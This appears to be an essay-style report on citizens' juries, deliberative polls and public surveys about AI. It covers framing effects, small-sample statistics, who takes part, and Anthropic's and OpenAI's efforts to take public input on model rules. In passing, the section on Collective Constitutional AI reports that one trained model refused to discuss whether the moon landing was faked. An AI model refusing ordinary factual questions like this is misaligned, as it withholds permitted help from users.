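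Everyone who read about a risk had also read about the benefits, but the reaction was still strongly negative. The paragraph about the risk came after the benefits, and people may give more weight to what they read last. A version with the benefits at the end would have tested this.

Adding a paragraph about a risk to the text about benefits raised British participants' sense of lost control by about 0.9 points on a seven-point scale. Five hours of deliberation in Norway raised support for AI by 0.8 to 1.0 points, also on a seven-point scale. The questions were different, and the British participants answered straight after reading, so their reaction may have been short-lived. But the comparison suggests that a different briefing could offset much of a change as large as Norway's.

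A description can also change what an answer about support means. Wuttke and colleagues asked whether the state should use more AI, less AI or about the same amount. Among those who read about officials, 45% wanted more, compared with 23% of those who read about AI's benefits. The second group had just read about a government that already used AI, and many may have thought that was enough, so the lower figure does not necessarily mean they had turned against it.

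The risk paragraphs changed the system being described as well as the wording. A system whose decisions people can't fully challenge is worse than one with a working appeal, so someone can consistently support the system with the appeal and oppose the other. This is a problem for mini-publics because organisers decide whether the briefing mentions appeals. The Norwegian questions about AI in parole decisions, for example, did not say whether a prisoner could challenge the result.

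### Whether discussion weakens framing

Experiments on other subjects suggest that discussion can cancel the effect of framing, but only if the people in the group have seen different frames. In their 2003 article *Framing and Deliberation*, the political scientists James Druckman and Kjersten Nelson had participants read one of two descriptions of a proposal to reform campaign finance, one stressing free speech and the other the influence of special interests. Among people who didn't discuss the proposal, the description they read affected their opinions. Discussion removed this effect in groups that mixed readers of both descriptions, but made no difference in groups whose members had all read the same one.

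Druckman's *Political Preference Formation* (2004) tested frames that state the same facts in different words. In the best-known example, a disease threatens 600 people, and one programme will certainly save 200 of them. People tend to choose that programme when they read that 200 will live, but gamble on a riskier one when they read that 400 will die. Discussion weakened the effect much more in groups whose members had read different wordings than in groups whose members had all read the same one.

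The likely reason is that someone who has read only about the 200 survivors may never think of the 400 deaths until another member of the group mentions them. If nobody in the group has thought of them, talking for longer may not help. Discussion can also go wrong for social reasons. Mendelberg's review of research on group discussion, *The Deliberative Citizen*, found that people sometimes deliberate with empathy, equality and open minds, but that attempts to deliberate can backfire.

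A citizens' jury is mixed in some respects, because jurors bring different experiences of hospitals, employers and the police. In *Project explAIn* they also heard one witness argue for accuracy and another for explanation. Their discussions could therefore weaken the effect of a one-sided newspaper story that some of them had read. But all 36 jurors saw the same three systems with the same accuracy figures, and watched the same kidney patient. In that respect each jury was like Druckman and Nelson's groups whose members had all read the same article, so five days of discussion may have done little to weaken the framing.

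Jurors can sometimes get around the organisers' framing by asking for more information. The Australian jurors listed what they still didn't know, and the researchers found material on it. But people seldom ask for evidence about a problem that hasn't occurred to them, and the British jurors did not mention bias in the stroke system.

Organisers could apply the mixed-group result by giving half the jurors a booklet that describes errors and the other half one that describes correct decisions, then putting jurors from both halves in every discussion group. Votes before and after the discussion would show whether the wording mattered at first and whether talking removed the effect.

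### How much 36 votes can show

Even if the framing was fair, 36 people are a small sample. A 95% Wilson interval gives the range of population shares reasonably compatible with a sample's result, and it works better than the ordinary margin of error for small samples and for shares close to 0% or 100%. In criminal justice, 15 of the 36 jurors chose full explanation, which gives an interval of about 27% to 58%, so the population share could be anywhere from little more than a quarter to a majority. In the kidney scenario, 33 chose no explanation, which gives an interval of about 78% to 97%, a large majority even at the low end.

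These intervals assume that the jurors were a random sample and voted independently. The organisers did not draw a random sample, and the jurors spent five days talking to one another. A persuasive juror, a good question to a witness or a memorable comparison can move several votes at once. For example, one Coventry group's comparison of a kidney patient with a lottery winner may have influenced more than one member.

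Statisticians allow for similar answers within a group by dividing the number of people by 1 + (m − 1) × r, where m is the size of each group and r measures how alike answers are within a group compared with answers from different groups. If r is 0, the 36 jurors count as 36 independent people. If r is 1, everyone in a jury votes the same way and there are only two observations, one for each jury. The effective number of people falls quickly as r rises. It is closer to 2 than to 36 once r is above about 0.05, and it drops to about 13 when r is 0.1 and about 6 when r is 0.3.

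| Vote | Share of jurors | Interval if jurors are independent | Interval if r is 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kidney: no explanation | 92% | 78% to 97% | 66% to 98% |
| Stroke: no explanation | 86% | 71% to 94% | 60% to 96% |
| Recruitment: partial explanation | 56% | 40% to 70% | 31% to 78% |
| Criminal justice: full explanation | 42% | 27% to 58% | 20% to 67% |

The value of 0.1 for r is an assumption, and the recruitment votes, taken at face value, imply a value of about 0.3. In Coventry, 14 of the 18 jurors chose the middle system, compared with 6 of the 18 in Manchester, where the votes split equally between all three systems. Fisher's exact test, which suits small numbers, gives a probability of about 0.02 that chance alone would produce a difference at least this large. The difference may come from the cities themselves or from how the two discussions went.

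That estimate is probably too high for the juries in general. The juries disagreed only in the recruitment scenario, and their votes in the other three were similar in both cities. With four scenarios, there were four chances for a difference to appear. Multiplying the probability by four, a common correction, gives about 0.07, which is above the usual significance threshold of 0.05.

But that similarity may come partly from the shared witnesses and materials. Anything that moved both juries in the same direction would make them agree without making either more representative of the public. Because both juries had the same briefing, they provide only one observation of how the briefing affected the votes.

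The contrast between fields is much more reliable than any single percentage, because the same jurors voted in every scenario. At least 25 of the 36 chose the unexplained system in the kidney scenario but not in the criminal justice one, and at most three did the reverse. Chance can't plausibly explain this, and neither can unusually trusting jurors, who would have chosen the unexplained system in both. Unusual jurors could still have made the contrast larger or smaller than it would be among the public, and the contrast combines the effect of the field with that of the witness.

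The Norwegian poll has a milder version of the same problem. It had more and smaller groups, so its results depend less on how any one conversation went. But *Knowledge and Support for Artificial Intelligence in the Public Sector* uses a regression that treats the 118 deliberators' answers as independent, even though they talked in groups. If the groups had ten members each, the gain in support for AI in parole decisions would stay clearly above zero unless r was higher than about 0.17.

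### Who agrees to take part

The British organisers advertised for jurors, so all of them had chosen to apply, and nearly nine in ten came through a job website. People who look at job advertisements may be out of work or unhappy in their jobs, and they are more likely than most to have been rejected without explanation. This could have affected the recruitment scenario in particular, where 27 of the 36 jurors chose a system that gave at least some explanation. Online recruitment probably also missed some of the oldest people. Van der Veer and colleagues note that only 47% of people aged 75 and over in the UK used the internet in 2019, compared with 91% of all adults.

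Random invitations are fairer, but people still choose whether to take part. In Australia, fewer than 2 in 100 invitations produced an eligible reply, and in Norway fewer than 1 in 100 of the people invited took part. According to register data in the Norwegian supplement, 61% of participants had higher education, compared with about 37% of everyone invited. Voters were also overrepresented (81% of participants, 69% of those invited), and people over 70 were underrepresented (9% of participants, 16% of those invited). Participants closely resembled the other people invited in gender and income.

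Organisers can correct some sampling bias through stratified selection, which means filling quotas so that the jury matches the population. Suppose that 40% of people under 45 and 60% of older people want full explanations, and that each age group is half of the population, so 50% of the population wants them. If 80% of applicants are under 45 and the organisers pick from them at random, they can expect 44% of the jury to want full explanations. With age quotas, the expected figure is 50%.

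But suppose that, in both age groups, applicants are 15 points less likely than other people their age to want full explanations, perhaps because they like technology. A jury with perfect age quotas would then have 35% in favour, because quotas only correct for characteristics that the organisers measure.

The same applies to weights, which count some participants' answers more heavily afterwards. The Norwegian researchers weighted their results by age, gender and county, and got essentially the same answers. But they didn't weight by education, one of the biggest imbalances, so this check is limited. Even so, education alone is unlikely to have produced the result. For the gain on parole to disappear in a group with the same share of graduates as the population, graduates would have had to move towards AI by about 2.5 points out of 7 while everyone else moved away from it by about 1.5. Participants'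 interest in AI is harder to rule out as an explanation, because no register records it.

The British organisers tried to deal with hidden differences by matching jurors' attitudes as well as their ages. The share of jurors uncomfortable with full automation was 64%, the same as in the national survey, which makes it less likely that the juries were full of enthusiasts. The jurors may still have differed from the public on the question they had to answer, since someone can dislike automation and still care more about accuracy than explanation.

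Frost, Aquino and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Evidence of Rigour in Empirical Deliberative Democratic Methods*, describe critics who object to choosing people for their opinions. These critics say that it treats views as fixed, private and measurable in advance, whereas deliberation assumes that people form their views by talking. The objection has some force, but starting views still affect which arguments come up. A jury in which everyone began comfortable with automation would probably hear fewer doubts about it.

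The RSA, which has run its own juries on AI, asks jurors to represent their community, so that they consider more than their own interests, but doesn't claim that they are statistically representative of it. On that view, a jury's reasons are more useful than its percentages, because they can show policymakers what informed people might care about, even if nobody knows how many people would agree.

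Samples of experts have the same problems and are harder to correct. A jury organiser can look up how many people of each age live in England, but there is no equivalent census of AI researchers. Most of the practitioners in Jakesch and colleagues' survey answered an open call on Twitter, and three-quarters of the places at the British roundtables went to the private sector. When self-selected experts disagree with self-selected members of the public, the difference could come from who chose to take part in either group.

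### Inviting more of the people affected

A group that mirrors the population may include almost nobody directly affected by the decision. If 5% of adults claim a benefit, a random jury of 24 will have one claimant on average and a 29% chance of having none. Dong and colleagues found that claimants were less willing than others to let AI decide claims, and that non-claimants tended to underestimate the difference. A jury without claimants may therefore misjudge what claimants want and not realise it.

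Organisers could invite eight claimants instead. To estimate what the whole public thinks, they could count each claimant as 0.15 of a vote and each of the other 16 jurors as 1.425 votes, which restores the claimants' 5% share. This weighting would make the estimate less precise, about as precise as one based on 18 equally weighted votes. The organisers could also report the claimants' votes separately, although eight people are too few for a reliable percentage.

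Weighting the votes corrects for the extra claimants in the count, but not for their influence on the other jurors. Sixteen people who have spent days with eight claimants may vote differently from people who have met one or none. This influence distorts the result if the jury is meant to predict what the public would think after an ordinary briefing. But if the jury is meant to find a fair policy, hearing from people who know what a wrongful refusal does to a household is a reason to trust the result more.

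Kyi and colleagues take the second approach further by proposing "consent assemblies", in which randomly chosen people would decide on behalf of those whose data an organisation wants to use. The assembly would represent the people affected, who need not be a country's whole population. This works best when it is clear who those people are. But a parole system affects prisoners, their families, past victims and anyone a released prisoner might harm. A jury made up mainly of prisoners or of victims would leave out people with an equally serious interest.

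### People who are wary of AI

Some Deliberative Polls on AI, including the Norwegian one, use an automated moderator. This could put off people whose doubts about AI should be heard in the discussion. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Deliberation*, showed 1,850 Germans descriptions of tasks involved in running a discussion, such as summarising arguments, checking facts and dealing with disruption. Each participant saw six tasks, three done by AI and three by people, and said how interested they would be in joining.

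Interest was 0.30 points lower on average when AI did the task, a small drop compared with how much the answers varied. But the size of the drop depended heavily on people's opinions of AI. It grew by 0.13 points for each extra point on a scale of how risky they thought AI was. Interest would fall by about 0.56 points for someone two points more worried than average, and hardly at all for someone two points less worried. People who saw more benefits in AI were also less likely to be put off.

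Demographic quotas may not correct for this, because Jungherr and Rauchfleisch found that the divide doesn't follow familiar divides such as education. An organiser could fill every quota and still lose the people most worried about AI. To find out whether sceptics are staying away, organisers could offer human moderators or ask everyone who declines an invitation one question about AI.

The experiment measured only stated interest, and people can say they are interested in an event without giving up a day to attend. This may be why education made no significant difference to the Germans' interest, although in Norway graduates were far more likely to attend. People might also object less to an automated moderator once they had tried one.

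If sceptics did stay away from the Norwegian poll, its control group would not correct for their absence, since the controls had also agreed to take part in an online discussion. The comparison can still show that deliberation changed the participants' minds, but not whether it would change the minds of people who refuse to come. They might hold firmer views and change them less, or start with less support and have more room to increase it.

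### Scoring the Australian jury

Frost and colleagues developed a checklist, the Citizens' Jury Rigour and Improvement framework (C-JuRI), for judging how well organisers have run a jury. They based it on criteria from the OECD, an international organisation of mostly wealthy countries. The checklist's 77 items cover how jurors were selected, the evidence, the facilitation and how freely the jury reached its final decision. Evaluators check the items against a juror questionnaire, transcripts of the discussions and the organisers' documents.

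Researchers applied a 77-item questionnaire to the Australian jury on AI in health care. They found evidence that the jury met 67 items, though they saw room for improvement on 11 of those. The jury failed three items. One didn't apply, and the researchers had added the other six too late to ask the jurors about them.

The jury did well on discussion. Transcripts show jurors giving reasons, using the evidence and weighing trade-offs. The share who felt knowledgeable about AI rose from 11% to 86%, and every juror felt that the group respected their opinions. But nearly a third thought they had too little time, even though each had worked for at least 24 hours, and three of the 28 did not agree that everyone had an equal chance to speak.

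The gaps in the score mostly concern framing. All three failures were about openness. The organisers did not publish the names of everyone who influenced the design, tell jurors who had chosen the evidence, or publicly declare the conflicts of interest of those who chose it. The six late questions include whether the jury's question was biased, whether the evidence covered everything important and whether facilitators tried to influence the result. So the evaluation is least informative about how organisers are most likely to shape a jury's conclusions.

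Three of the four people who judged the evidence had also helped to run the jury. Frost and colleagues disclose this and suggest using an independent observer in future. They also say it was hard to judge how fully the jury met an item, because one or two good quotations could show that jurors had considered trade-offs, but not how often they had done so or how many had joined in.

The British juries would fail the item on selection, which requires a lottery or another method that gives everyone an equal chance. But the organisers named the witnesses and published their instructions and slides, which makes it easier for outsiders to spot problems such as the mismatch between witnesses. Even a perfect score would not show that a jury's conclusions were independent of its framing. To test that, organisers would need to run a second jury with a different briefing.

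### Which findings have survived a change

Some findings have held up when other researchers changed the participants or the framing, and others have not.

| Finding | What changed | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| People favour accuracy over explanation more in medicine than in criminal justice or hiring | New participants, no witnesses and no discussion | It held, but the gap was much smaller |
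| Most jurors choose the middle system in recruitment | A second jury with the same materials | It held in Coventry but not in Manchester |
| Explanation counts for more than performance in medicine | A new country, Singapore | It held |
| Explanation counts for more than performance in medicine | Options that include a system worse than a specialist | Most British jurors put accuracy first |
| Deliberation raises support for AI in Norwegian public services | Weights, and an allowance for which of the two events people attended | It held |
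| AI experts are more favourable to AI than the public | A new country, different questions and a different sample of experts | It held overall, with exceptions |
| Benefit claimants are less willing than others to let AI decide claims | A new country and a different benefit | It held |

The difference between medicine and other fields also depends on the type of question. When Holm and Ploug asked Danes to rate how important a human explanation was, without having to give anything up for it, medical diagnosis ranked first. The RSA's juries considered other questions and still had different priorities in each field. People do seem to want different things in different fields, but the field where they value explanation most depends on what they have to give up for it.

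Support for AI also rose among the Australian jurors, though that study had no control group. But the dementia jury became less favourable to the practice it discussed, so deliberation doesn't always make people more favourable to what they discuss. Nobody has repeated the Norwegian poll with a briefing that gives more attention to the risks that Wuttke and colleagues described. It would be worth doing, because the American workers who read experts' comments about AI became more or less favourable to it depending on the comments.

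No one has tested how the British witnesses, or the 75%, 85% and 95% accuracy levels, affected the juries' votes. The Australian, Irish and Brussels juries each met once, with one set of speakers, so no one knows which of their recommendations another group would have written. None of these studies gave professionals and the public the same two framings to compare how much each group's answers changed. A paragraph about appeals might change a lawyer's answer less than a shop assistant's, because the lawyer had already thought of appeals. The gap between experts and the public would then depend on whether the briefing included that paragraph.

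## What the findings mean for choosing the values of AI systems

A hospital buying stroke software has to weigh accuracy against explanation for one task, but a chatbot's developer has to set rules for every subject its users might raise. Some developers have asked the public to help. Anthropic and OpenAI did this after publishing their own rules, so their projects also show how far the public's wishes differed from those rules.

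### A constitution from the public

In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation, asked about 1,000 Americans to choose rules for a chatbot. Anthropic was training its Claude models with a method called Constitutional AI. In this method, a grader model picks whichever of two answers better fits a written principle, and the chatbot learns to give answers of that kind. Anthropic employees had written the list of principles, which the company calls a constitution. *Collective Constitutional AI*, Anthropic's post about the project, acknowledges that this gave the company an outsized role in selecting the values.

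Participants voted on one another's short statements on a website called Polis. They could agree, disagree or pass, and after 30 votes they could add their own statements. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024), the research article on the project, reports that 1,002 people cast 38,252 votes and submitted 1,127 statements. The organisers cut these to 275 by removing duplicates, nonsense and anything offensive or irrelevant. Participants heard no witnesses and held no discussions, and most were giving their first answers, although Anthropic describes the process as online deliberation.

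To choose among the statements, the researchers used software to sort voters into two groups based on how they voted. They scored each statement by multiplying the share of one group that agreed with it by the share of the other group that did. They then took the highest-scoring statements until they had 95 distinct ideas, as many as in the company's constitution. The cut-off was a score of about 0.72. A statement that 86% of each group supports scores 0.74 and is included. If 95% of the larger group but only 50% of the smaller group support a statement, it scores 0.48 and is excluded, even though about 79% of all voters agree with it.

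*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) criticises the process as a kind of majority rule. The cut-off was much stricter than a majority, and it protected the smaller of the two groups. But it protected only groups the software had identified. If a religious minority made up 5% of each group, a statement that all its members rejected could still score 0.90.

About half of the concepts in the public's constitution also appeared in Anthropic's. The public put more emphasis on objectivity, impartiality and accessibility for people with disabilities, and more often described good behaviour to aim for than bad behaviour to avoid. Like the comparison between the health juries' recommendations and *FUTURE-AI*, this one is between two documents. Anthropic's employees did not vote on the public's statements, and they might have supported many that they had not thought to write.

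Anthropic then trained two models that differed only in their constitution. They did equally well on tests of language and mathematics, but the model trained on the public's constitution showed less bias on all nine social dimensions in a standard test. It was also more likely to answer contentious factual questions. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, it explained the evidence, while the other model refused. Anthropic reported no significant difference in how harmless people found the models. Huang and colleagues reported a barely significant difference, apparently in favour of the company's constitution. The difference was small, since a gap of 22 points on their rating scale means people would prefer the higher-rated model in about 53% of comparisons.

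The project did not find out how the public would trade one value against another. Its constitution includes principles favouring clear, concise answers and balanced answers that reflect all sides, but a balanced answer may need to be long. Huang and colleagues included each principle independently and left the model to resolve such conflicts. The experiment is now mostly of historical interest. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) describes Claude's current constitution as emphasising character and virtue, in contrast to OpenAI's principles and rules.

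### OpenAI's survey and the 2026 revision

OpenAI's public Model Spec sets out how the company wants its models to behave. For *Collective alignment* (2025), OpenAI recruited about 1,000 people in 19 countries, around a third of them in the United States. Each person ranked four possible answers to between 5 and 20 prompts on subjects where the best answer is debatable, and explained the rankings in writing. They did not review the Spec itself. Writing reasons may have made some people think harder, but participants did not discuss the prompts with one another, so this too was a survey rather than deliberation.

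OpenAI had a reasoning model rank the same answers according to the Spec, and people agreed with the model about 80% of the time on average. If OpenAI counted pairs of answers, a random ranking would have agreed on half of them, so 80% is less impressive than it sounds. Some of the agreement may also come from the model's training on human preference data rather than from the Spec. People agreed with the model most on honesty, fairness and objectivity, and disagreed mainly about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

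According to LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025), OpenAI clarified that its models may write political content for a broad or unspecified audience. But it declined to allow more political content tailored to particular audiences, despite substantial support among participants, because of the risk of targeting individuals on a large scale. It also put off allowing erotica for consenting adults until it had done more research.

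Someone who ranks four versions of a persuasive letter has little reason to think about a campaign that sends a million such letters. OpenAI acknowledges that participants judged answers in isolation, without weighing such risks, whereas its own staff discussed them during an internal review. The study therefore compares members of the public who had not deliberated with company staff who had, which is the reverse of comparing a jury with an ordinary survey of experts. After hearing about targeting, participants might have sided with the company, or they might have accepted the risk for the sake of free expression. We don't know which, because OpenAI did not go back to them with its final proposals.

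On 29 October 2026, OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec around five values: faithfulness to human intent, minimising harm, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need good judgement in situations their instructions don't address. *Our approach to the Model Spec* says the company is investing in public input such as the 2025 survey, but it is unclear whether the October revision used any.

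Mowshowitz points out that few people would disagree with the five values, but the values often conflict. He also criticises many of the new examples because their answers are obvious, so they don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases. OpenAI would have to ask the public about those cases to fill that gap, because a vote on separate principles would not.

### Experts and the public taking turns

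*Democratic Policy Development using Collective Dialogues and AI* (Konya, Schirch and colleagues, 2023) describes a process, part of an OpenAI programme, in which the public and experts took turns working on guidelines for how AI assistants should handle medical advice, vaccine information, and wars and conflicts. For each subject, 200 to 300 Americans learned about the issue, wrote answers to open questions and voted on one another's answers. The researchers chose answers with support across demographic groups, and GPT-4, a language model, turned them into draft clauses. Experts suggested changes, a second public group gave feedback on the revised draft, and about 1,000 other people voted on the final version.

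This was closer to deliberation than either company's project, because participants received information and considered other people's views before judging. But they communicated only by exchanging written answers through a website. After taking part, more of them believed that the public had useful insights into how AI assistants should answer difficult questions. There was no control group, so it is unclear whether this change came from what they had read or from the pleasure of being consulted.

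The draft on medical advice told assistants to rely on "trusted sources" without specifying which. After doctors commented, the researchers added a ranking with medical societies' guidelines at the top, followed by combined analyses of several studies, single randomised trials, observational studies and doctors' opinions. Guidelines contain judgements about which harms matter, so adding the ranking was more than a technical correction. The Australian jury on dementia disagreed with doctors' guidelines about testing people without symptoms, and an assistant that followed the ranking would give the guidelines priority over the jury's view.

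In the final votes, 75% of participants supported the guidelines on medical advice, 78% those on vaccines and 81% those on wars. Support was at least 70% in every demographic group the researchers checked, including both main political parties. Most participants therefore accepted the guidelines, but they might have accepted a version without the experts' changes just as readily. Researchers could test this by having half of the voters judge that version. Konya and colleagues also had no developer's rules to compare the guidelines with. They used GPT-4 to check for conflicts with the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, and it found none.

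### Who should have the final say

Huang and colleagues argue that developers should not decide alone how their models behave. They draw on the philosopher Iason Gabriel, who holds that the task is to find principles people widely regard as fair, rather than to discover the true moral theory and program it into machines. On this view, a machine-learning researcher can estimate how many errors a stroke system will make, but has no special authority to decide how many errors to accept in exchange for an explanation. Experts' priorities also vary with their employer and their politics, so leaving the decision to experts would mean choosing which experts to ask.

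One objection is that facts and weights can't be cleanly separated. The philosopher Richard Rudner argued in 1953 that scientists must decide how much evidence is enough to accept a claim, and that this depends on how bad a mistake would be. Stroke software raises the same problem. Suppose 100 of every 1,000 patients tested have had a stroke. On a cautious setting, the software misses 5 strokes and raises 90 false alarms, while on a strict setting it misses 40 and raises 10. The strict setting is 95% accurate and the cautious one 90.5%, so an engineer who considers only accuracy will choose the strict one. But if a missed stroke does five times as much harm as a false alarm, the strict setting does nearly twice as much harm overall.

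The engineer has made a value judgement, perhaps without noticing, but that doesn't mean engineers are the right people to make it. *Pluralistic-Alignment Urbanism* (Mushkani, 2026) makes a similar point about software that scores city streets and concludes that residents should help write the criteria. When officials treat a score as objective, people find it hard to challenge the choices behind it. The engineer could likewise show a jury both settings and ask which it preferred. But a real system involves many such choices, and a jury has time for only a few. Someone who understands the system has to pick the ones that matter, which gives experts influence even if the jury makes the final decision.

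Lay groups also depend on experts for their information, as the Australian health jury did on its speakers. Critics can argue that a jury is less independent than it seems if experts choose the facts it hears. Defenders can reply that everyone relies on other people's expertise. A radiologist relies on statisticians, and a judge relies on medical witnesses but still decides the case. This reply is strongest when the jury hears witnesses who disagree, because discussion does little to correct a framing that all the jurors share.

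Konya and colleagues argue that good policy on most issues requires expertise the public lacks, so they limit their process to subjects people can learn about quickly. OpenAI also wanted more expert input before making consequential changes to its Spec. These are good reasons to involve experts in drafting, but they don't settle who should approve the draft. Konya and colleagues put the final guidelines to a public vote, while OpenAI made the final decision itself.

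A middle view gives the public and experts different jobs. The blogger Xiyue (2026), in *What an AI Citizens' Assembly Should—and Should Not—Decide*, proposes that citizens' assemblies, which are larger versions of citizens' juries, should decide what society values and how much risk it will bear. Specialists would diagnose technical incidents, because this requires speed and specialised knowledge, and sharing the details might be dangerous. Officials would respond to emergencies within limits set in advance by an assembly, and an assembly would later review whether they had acted legitimately. OpenAI's *Shaping artificial intelligence through collective intelligence* reports that Saffron Huang and Divya Siddarth, who helped to lead the public constitution project, also emphasise combining public and expert input.

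An assembly could decide how to weigh accuracy against explanation, leaving engineers to measure how well each system performs. For stroke software, the assembly might allow a system that doesn't explain its decisions only if it made at least 50 fewer errors per 1,000 patients than the best system that gave full reasons. If the unexplained system were 95% accurate and the explained one 75%, the difference would be 200 errors, and the hospital could use the unexplained system. If developers improved the explained system to 93%, the difference would fall to 20 errors and the hospital would have to switch, without needing another assembly.

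Such a rule works only if the assembly makes it precise. If it doesn't, experts decide what the rule means, as the doctors did with "trusted sources", and the edited text should then go back to the public. An assembly that reviews officials' conduct also has to rely partly on records those officials kept. OpenAI's arrangement is almost the reverse of Xiyue's. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that the company writes the Model Spec and sets the boundaries, while developers and users direct the models within them. In the 2025 survey, the company was least likely to adopt public proposals about the highest levels of its rules.

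### First answers or considered judgements

Whoever has the final say, organisers must decide whether to ask people before or after they have discussed the question. Mushkani did both in Montréal, where 12 residents in three focus groups scored photographs of streets for qualities such as accessibility and inclusivity, first alone and then, after discussion, by agreeing on a group score. The group judgements were "not simple averages of individual scores". In several cases, people reinterpreted a criterion, noticed different details or revised their earlier ratings.

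An invented example shows why this can happen. Three people rate a street's accessibility at 8, 8 and 2 out of 10, an average of 6. The third then points out a step that would stop a wheelchair, and the group agrees on 2. A developer who trained a model on the average would teach it that the street was fairly accessible. But the group might also have agreed on 2 because the third person was forceful and the others wanted to finish. Keeping the individual scores and the group's reasons as well as the final score makes it easier to tell which happened. Mushkani's groups were small and judged streets, so we can't tell from them how much discussion would change judgements about stroke software or parole.

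The judgements people reach after deliberating are a better basis for a rule about accuracy and explanation than their first answers, which may rest on mistakes that a good briefing would correct. First answers are useful for predicting how people will react to a system. Even if a jury accepts unexplained diagnoses after learning that patients seldom ask for reasons, most patients will not have sat on the jury, and some will ask for an explanation.

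Cost is the main argument for relying on first answers. Konya and colleagues say a citizens' assembly costs hundreds of thousands or even millions of dollars, compared with about $10,000 for each run of their own process. A developer might try to save more money by having a language model predict what a jury would conclude. The platform that Konya and colleagues used can simulate a discussion, but moderators use this feature for the more modest purpose of testing their questions beforehand.

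In passages of its revised Spec that Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI tells its models to consider how an individual user might respond to new information or more time to think, and to help the user reflect. But a model that expects a user to change their mind must not act as if they already had. The same reasoning applies to a simulated jury. Even an accurate prediction would deny the public the chance to question the witnesses, reject the options or surprise the organisers.

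### The whole population or the people affected

Huang and colleagues advise organisers to state which public they mean, because different publics have different values. Their project sampled US adults but excluded people who had neither read about generative AI nor discussed it with friends or family. Excluding them made the statements more relevant, but an employer or a bank can use AI on people who have never taken an interest in it. OpenAI's survey excluded people who couldn't read English. Quotas for age or gender cannot correct for either exclusion.

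A general-purpose chatbot may affect nearly everyone, so a sample of the whole population is a sensible place to start. For a system that decides benefit claims, though, an average for the whole population could hide what claimants want, because they are warier than other people of letting AI decide. Organisers could report claimants' and non-claimants' answers separately, and the authority could explain publicly why it followed one group or the other.

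The Montréal project trained a model to predict an overall score and separate scores for six groups of residents, defined by how people described themselves. The group scores can show disagreements that the overall score hides. Mushkani warns that such broad categories can also hide differences within a group. One claimant may need money by Friday and prefer a quick decision, while another in the same group may have a complicated illness and want to explain it to a caseworker.

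### One general rule or a rule for each field

The *Project explAIn* votes show that much can depend on whether a developer combines answers from different fields. For stroke, 31 of the 36 jurors chose the 95% accurate system and 5 chose the 85% one. For criminal justice, 8 chose the 95% system, 13 the 85% one and 15 the 75% one. The table applies three possible rules to these votes.

| Rule | Hospital's system | Police force's system | Jurors who chose it for the hospital | Jurors who chose it for the police |
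|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most votes in each field | 95% accurate, no explanation | 75% accurate, full explanation | 31 | 15 |
| Most votes in the two fields combined | 95% accurate, no explanation | 95% accurate, no explanation | 31 | 8 |
| System closest to the average accuracy chosen | 85% accurate, partial explanation | 85% accurate, partial explanation | 5 | 13 |

When the votes are combined, the unexplained system wins with 39 out of 72, mostly because nearly all the jurors chose it for strokes. The police would then have to use the system that the fewest jurors wanted for them. Averaging the accuracy of the jurors' choices instead gives 88%, which is closest to the 85% system. With that system, the hospital would make 100 more wrong diagnoses per 1,000 patients than with the unexplained one.

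Separate rules for each field avoid both results, but someone still has to decide how to count the votes within a field. In criminal justice, the 85% system would probably have beaten each of the others in a run-off. Someone also has to decide where one field ends and another begins. For example, a system that refuses patients an expensive drug could come under healthcare or be grouped with recruitment.

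It may therefore be better to base rules on features of the decision, such as whether the person can use the reasons to challenge it or to do better next time. Participants in the forum on AI agents also distinguished tasks by risk. Rules based on features could cover new uses that no jury has considered. But van der Veer and colleagues' jurors voted on whole scenarios, so researchers would need to vary the features separately to find which mattered.

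A chatbot needs a way to tell which rules apply, because the same model may answer both doctors and police officers. Some questions also fall under two sets of rules. Konya and colleagues produced separate guidelines for medical advice and vaccine information, and both apply when someone asks whether to get a vaccine. The medical guidelines put medical societies' recommendations above individual studies, while the vaccine guidelines put medical journals above information from drug companies. If a society's recommendation relied on a company's data and a journal article contradicted the recommendation, the chatbot would have no clear instruction on which to follow.

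### Recording the disagreement that remains

Consensus methods often remove the most disputed questions. In Anthropic's project, the organisers left out a statement that put the common good above individual rights and another that put individual liberty above collective welfare, because neither had enough support in both groups. This kept the constitution from taking sides, but a user can still ask the model for advice on a policy that sets liberty against welfare, and the developer's other principles and training data will influence its answer. Konya and colleagues acknowledge the same limitation in their process, which does not directly handle cases where people disagree but someone must decide.

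Percentages can also mislead when they leave out neutral answers. In another part of the Montréal project, Mushkani trained an image generator on residents' preferences about public spaces. In 2,100 comparisons between images from the trained and original versions, residents preferred the trained version in 700, the original in 300 and neither in 1,100. Without the neutral answers, the trained version looks like a clear success with 70% of the choices, but it was preferred in only a third of all comparisons. Neutral answers were more common when the images looked alike, the description was vague or the image lacked the context needed to judge, so some residents probably needed a better question.

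Mushkani proposes that cities keep a "value register", a public record that separates questions on which people agree enough to set a standard from those they still dispute. Each version would show what had changed since the last. For the police system, an entry might record that 28 of 36 jurors wanted at least a partial explanation but were split between a partial and a full one. It would include both sides' reasons and the doubts about whether any system can predict reoffending. A larger, more representative group could then reconsider the question, perhaps after a trial had measured how accurate the explained systems really were.

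In the meantime, the police would still have to choose a system or keep making the decisions without one. OpenAI suggests that developers could eventually offer several default settings that reflect different values. This might suit a chatbot, whose users could choose, but offenders can't each choose the system that assesses them. For public systems, Mushkani would have standing groups of residents update the register and give them the right to recommend that officials revise or pause a system. Elected councillors would have to approve major changes in how officials use a system, and residents could complain or appeal. The groups' recommendations would not be binding, so officials could keep using a disputed system, but the register would make it harder for them to claim that the public had agreed to it.
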